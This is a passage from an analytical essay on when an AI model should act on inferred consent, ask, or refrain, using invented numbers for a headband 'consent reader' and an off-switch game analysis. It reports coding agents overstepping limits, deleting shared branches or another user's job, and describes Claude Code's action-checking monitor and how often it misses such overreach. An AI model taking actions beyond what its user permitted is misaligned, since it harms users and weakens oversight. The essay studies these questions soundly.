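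An assistant that sold the car because of a reading would face much stricter rules. Unless the person has specifically authorised it, Horiuchi would presumptively prohibit a system that infers someone's mental state and acts on it without a human decision in between, if it can override a consequential choice or speak for that person. Accepting an offer in Ana's name arguably does both. Even if she had authorised it, the sale would fall in the strictest tier of permitted uses, because it carries a foreseeable risk of a serious mistake that is hard to undo. The makers would need validation for this exact use, independent review, and a way to stop or reverse a sale. These rules would apply equally to the headband and the messages.

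One advantage of laws on neural data is that it is fairly easy to establish whether a device measures the nervous system, and much harder to establish whether a number in a database functions as a claim about somebody's mind. Surgery and devices that act on the brain also carry risks that text analysis does not, and Horiuchi adds duties for them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against treating all neural data as equally sensitive, since a crude headband recording may reveal little more than data that other laws already cover. Ana's messages probably reveal more about the car than her headband does.

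Horiuchi accepts that nobody has tested the thresholds between the tiers, but thinks the most serious objection is that the law should regulate only harmful acts. A rule that nobody may sell Ana's car without her clear instruction would protect the car without defining a mental state. Such a rule would be simpler to enforce, and Horiuchi would let it prevail where it works. But it would apply only once somebody tried to sell the car. An assistant could track Ana's doubts about the car all afternoon, store them and pass them to a dealer without breaking the rule.

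## Deciding whether to act, ask or refrain

Suppose Ana has given the assistant ongoing authorisation to check her headband for decisions about her father's car, so the reading itself does not wrong her. She is in her meeting, the offer expires in an hour, and the headband signals that she has decided to permit the sale. The assistant can accept the offer, message her or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the signal is to be right, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble asking her would cause.

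### How often a positive signal is right

Suppose that 10% of such offers meet a real decision to permit the sale. The reader detects 95% of these decisions and wrongly signals permission in 5% of the other cases. (No such reader exists, and the figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 offers, 100 meet a decision to permit, and the reader signals 95 of them. It also signals permission for 45 of the 900 owners who have given none. So 95 of its 140 signals are right:

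(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

A company could truthfully advertise this reader as 95% accurate, although almost a third of the sales it triggered would lack the owner's permission. That share is so high because few owners have given permission. The absence of a signal is much more reliable, since only five of the 860 owners without one have decided to permit the sale.

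A real reader would also have to get several things right at once. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that is 95% sure somebody is speaking to it, 95% sure who it is and 95% sure of the words. Its overall confidence in the command is only about 86%. A consent reader would likewise have to establish both that Ana has decided on something, rather than just wished for it, and that her decision is about this offer.

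Without the headband, the assistant would have to estimate the probability from Ana's messages and purchases. It would then face the difficulties described earlier, including how to notice the few people who would refuse.

### When acting is better than asking

Let p be the probability that Ana has decided to permit the sale, which is 0.68 after a signal. Let B be the benefit to her of a sale she has permitted, H the harm of a sale she has not permitted, and c the cost of asking her, such as the interruption. If she would answer truthfully and in time, the average value of each option is:

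- accepting at once: pB − (1 − p)H
- asking first: pB − c
- doing nothing: 0

Asking first produces every permitted sale and no others, at a cost of c. The first two options both contain pB, so it cancels out when we compare them. Accepting at once is better only if (1 − p)H is smaller than c, which means

p > 1 − c/H

As long as Ana can answer in time, the benefit of the sale doesn't affect whether the assistant should ask her first, so a generous offer is no reason to skip the question.

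With H = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is 99%. These values mean Ana would put up with 100 interruptions to prevent one sale she had not permitted. She would probably put up with more for her father's car, and at 1,000 interruptions the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The reader's 68% is far too low. To reach 99% at the same base rate, it would have to cut its false signals from 5% to about 0.1%, and that would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, its makers would have to test it on about 3,000 owners who had not given permission and get no false signals. They would also need to know what each owner had really decided, which is the labelling problem again. And a reader that never failed in a laboratory might still fail in a meeting room. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, about the company's own tests, that the absence of observed failures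 "does not establish reliability across settings".

An assistant that acts only when the threshold is met will still make mistakes. If it takes 1,000 actions a year without asking, each with a 99% chance of being permitted, about ten of them will lack permission. Under the formula with these values, ten violations are exactly as bad as 1,000 questions, though Ana might prefer one to the other.

The formula also assumes the mental-state view, on which a silent decision can give permission. If that view is wrong, selling the car at once would always lack Ana's permission, unless she was using the reader to express her decision. The case for acting is therefore strongest if the view is right, and even then the calculation doesn't support acting on this reader's output.

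### When to ask and when to do nothing

Asking is better than doing nothing if pB is greater than c. With B = 20 and c = 1, that is true whenever p is above 5%. The table compares four policies over the same 1,000 offers.

| Policy | Permitted sales | Sales without permission | Questions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask every owner | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
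| Ask only after a signal | 95 | 0 | 140 | 1,760 |
| Sell after a signal | 95 | 45 | 0 | −2,600 |

The same reader does serious damage if the assistant makes sales based on its signals, but is quite useful for choosing whom to ask. The assistant then asks 860 fewer questions and loses only five sales.

The table leaves out owners who have not yet decided but would agree once they heard about the offer. If more than one in 20 of the 860 owners without a signal would agree, asking them would be worthwhile too. The lack of a signal is therefore a poor reason not to tell Ana about an offer she has never seen.

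Software designers have used thresholds like these for decades. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that estimated from an email the probability that its reader wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. If the user was too busy to reply, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could set both thresholds.

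*CATWAY* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots that can carry out a command, ask about it or refuse it. With the losses assumed in its example, a robot should ask about an otherwise clear command if the chance that the command is unsafe exceeds about 5%. The robot also asks if acting and asking are equally good.

### The off-switch game

In these calculations, the assistant asks because its designers gave it a formula. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine built only to benefit a person would have its own reason to let her overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is uncertain what that is.

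If she switches the robot off exactly when the action would be bad for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) illustrates this with an assistant called Rob that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that she approves a booking worth 45 on average and a 10% chance that she declines, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 40.5 on average, still slightly better than booking at once.

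This result matches the act-or-ask formula with c = 0, where the threshold is 100%. The game also gives a helpful machine a reason to ask, which is that it might be wrong about what helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make an AI's uncertainty realistic, because an overconfident system is hard to correct and one that is too uncertain isn't much use.

The result depends on several assumptions. One is that asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking reduces it by more than 0.5, Rob should book the hotel without asking. Another is that the person is reasonably good at judging the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

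Her answer must also be reliable. Neth shows that if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. A mistaken "no" loses a booking worth 45 on average, while a correct one avoids a loss of only 5. The answer could be misleading because Rob misheard it or because Alice lied or deceived herself. This result is worrying because a machine that is wrongly confident about Alice's wishes could dismiss her refusal as noise.

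An assistant that doubts an answer can often check it. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and delay carries a small penalty. The best policy in that example is to ask for confirmation once and then act.

The off-switch game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants, but a consent reader is meant to be another source. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that an AI need never defer if it already observes everything the person observes. So in the game, an AI that could read her mind perfectly would have no reason to ask.

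That seriously limits what we can learn about consent from the game. In the game, a person's answer matters because it is evidence of what is good for her, whereas Ana's refusal settles the matter even if the sale would benefit her. An assistant that obeyed her only until it understood her interests perfectly would make the same mistake as Manson's surgeon, who treated the final decision as his own. The game gives an uncertain assistant a good reason to ask, but even a perfectly informed one should ask, because the car is Ana's.

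Garber and colleagues also show what the question should include. In their example, an assistant has file-deletion code that works on only one version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code suits, and the user knows which version she has. If they can't share what they know, always waiting for her approval is not the best policy, because she has to decide without knowing what the code would do. But if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to her. So when Ana's assistant asks whether to accept the offer, it should also tell her that the buyer plans to break up the car, which she may not know.

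### Deadlines and sales that can be undone

The threshold is lower when a mistake is easier to undo. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. Suppose the buyer gives Ana a week to cancel and leaves the car in her garage until then. If the car were sold without her permission, she might only have to send an awkward message, so H could fall to 3. With c = 1, the threshold would be 67%, just below the reader's 68%.

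But a right to cancel helps Ana only if she finds out about the sale and remembers to use it. It also doesn't make the sale permitted, just as someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking doesn't gain permission by returning it that evening. To keep her options open, the assistant would do better to look for steps that don't affect her rights, such as asking the buyer to hold the offer until tonight. Ferreira counts monitoring and deferring among an assistant's options, along with acting, asking and refraining.

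Urgency can also change the calculation, because Ana may not see the message in time. If she has only a 50% chance of answering before the offer expires, asking is worth 0.5pB − c. With B = 20, H = 100 and c = 1, accepting without asking is better when p is above 90%, down from 99%. At the reader's estimate of 68%, asking is still better than accepting or doing nothing.

If Ana can't be reached at all, the assistant can only accept or let the offer lapse. Accepting is better if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

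p > H/(H + B)

With the same values, the threshold is 83%, so the assistant should let the offer lapse even though its reader signals a yes. Reading Ana's mind would be pointless here, because neither a signal nor the lack of one would justify a sale. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for software that can run an unreliable check before acting. Once a mistake is bad enough, no result could make acting worthwhile, so the check is wasted. In Ana's case, the check would also intrude on her mental privacy.

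Whether to ask also depends on how disruptive the question is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which a robot receives a penalty of 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for asking a question. Under the simple formula, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 70%, but the actual threshold is 59% because the person's answer doesn't always help. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. For Ana, a silent message on her phone is much less disruptive than a call that makes her leave the meeting.

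The assistant can keep working after it sends the message. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can look for an answer themselves or ask a busy human. Under some conditions, the best policy is to submit the question and keep searching until the human is free. While it waits for Ana, the assistant could find out whether the buyer would take a different car for parts, or whether similar offers come up every week. If they do, she loses very little by letting this one lapse.

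### Asking for permission in practice

Developers of AI agents that write and run code have to decide when the agents should ask for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent originally asked by default before every file change and every command. Users soon stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans may need correcting more often, but people also seem to think harder about a question that describes what is going to happen.

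A high approval rate could just mean that most requests are harmless. To find out, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Still, the decline suggests that the number of requests was part of the problem.

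The act-or-ask formula assumes that people answer truthfully, an assumption that fails when they say yes out of habit. If asking prevents only 13.6% of unpermitted actions, the threshold in the first example falls from 99% to about 93%. Under the formula, an AI would therefore ask inattentive people less often, even though they are no better protected. Singh wants requests for consent to be explicit but not tedious, and these figures show why both matter. Unlike Ana, who made a decision but didn't express it, a user who clicks "approve" without reading expresses permission without having decided anything.

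In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, so software now decides which actions need the user's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that always allows the agent to read files and to make edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A second AI model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

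The checking model treats anything the agent has chosen on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic based its examples on real incidents:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent also tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.
- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.

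In both cases the user had asked for something, but the agent filled in the details wrongly, as an assistant would by taking "I should get rid of that car" as permission to sell it to the first bidder.

The check makes mistakes. In tests of an earlier version, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. So even with a written record of everything the user said, software can still misjudge what the user allowed.

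Auto mode still did better than the testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose different modes may do different work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. It recommends that users still review high-stakes changes themselves, and selling someone's inherited car would surely count as high-stakes.

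### Whether a violation of consent has a price

Some people will object to weighing the harm of an unpermitted sale against the benefits of permitted ones at all, because this treats Ana's consent as something that others can override if they pay enough. The problem is clearest when she can't be reached. With the reader at 68% and H = 100, the assistant should sell under the formula once B exceeds about 47. A buyer could therefore get the car by raising his bid far enough, even if Ana had not agreed. But an owner's right to refuse is supposed to hold however high the bid is.

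The calculation can also sacrifice one person's rights for other people's convenience. If 1,000 owners each have an assistant that sells something of theirs when it is 99% sure they would agree, about ten of them lose something they would not have agreed to sell, and the other 990 avoid having to answer a text message. Even if the total benefit equals the total harm, the convenience to the 990 does not compensate the ten.

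One response is to make H much larger, but an infinite H would raise the threshold to 100%. The assistant could then never sell anything, even after Ana had written "yes", because somebody else might have picked up her phone. Every way of finding out whether she agrees can go wrong, so the assistant has to accept some risk of error or never act.

A more promising approach is to use thresholds within limits set by fixed prohibitions. In Claude Code, for example, the checking model is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, however useful that might be. A user who wants to do it has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. For Ana, the rule could be that the assistant never permanently gives up her property unless she has expressly told it to. Without that instruction, no estimate of p and no bid, however high, could justify a sale. The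 assistant would use thresholds for decisions the rule leaves open, such as whether to interrupt her about an offer or confirm an ambiguous answer.

Under this reply, the assistant must still judge how likely it is that Ana has given the instruction the rule requires. Claude Code's checking model usually failed at exactly this sort of judgement. But setting a threshold for how clear an instruction must be is different from setting a price for acting without one. The threshold concerns the evidence that she agreed, which a higher bid doesn't improve. If the assistant wrongly judges that she agreed and sells the car, it has broken the rule, and Ana is owed the car's return or compensation. On the pricing approach, the same sale would count as an expected loss under a good policy.

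Ana could also set a threshold herself, as LookOut's users did. She might write, "Accept offers for my old books without asking if you're 90% sure I'd agree." The AI would sell some books she would rather have kept, but she would have accepted that risk by giving the instruction.

She has given no such instruction about the car, so the assistant should tell her about the offer and ask the buyer for more time. If she doesn't answer within the hour, the assistant should let the offer lapse, even if the reader has signalled a yes throughout.
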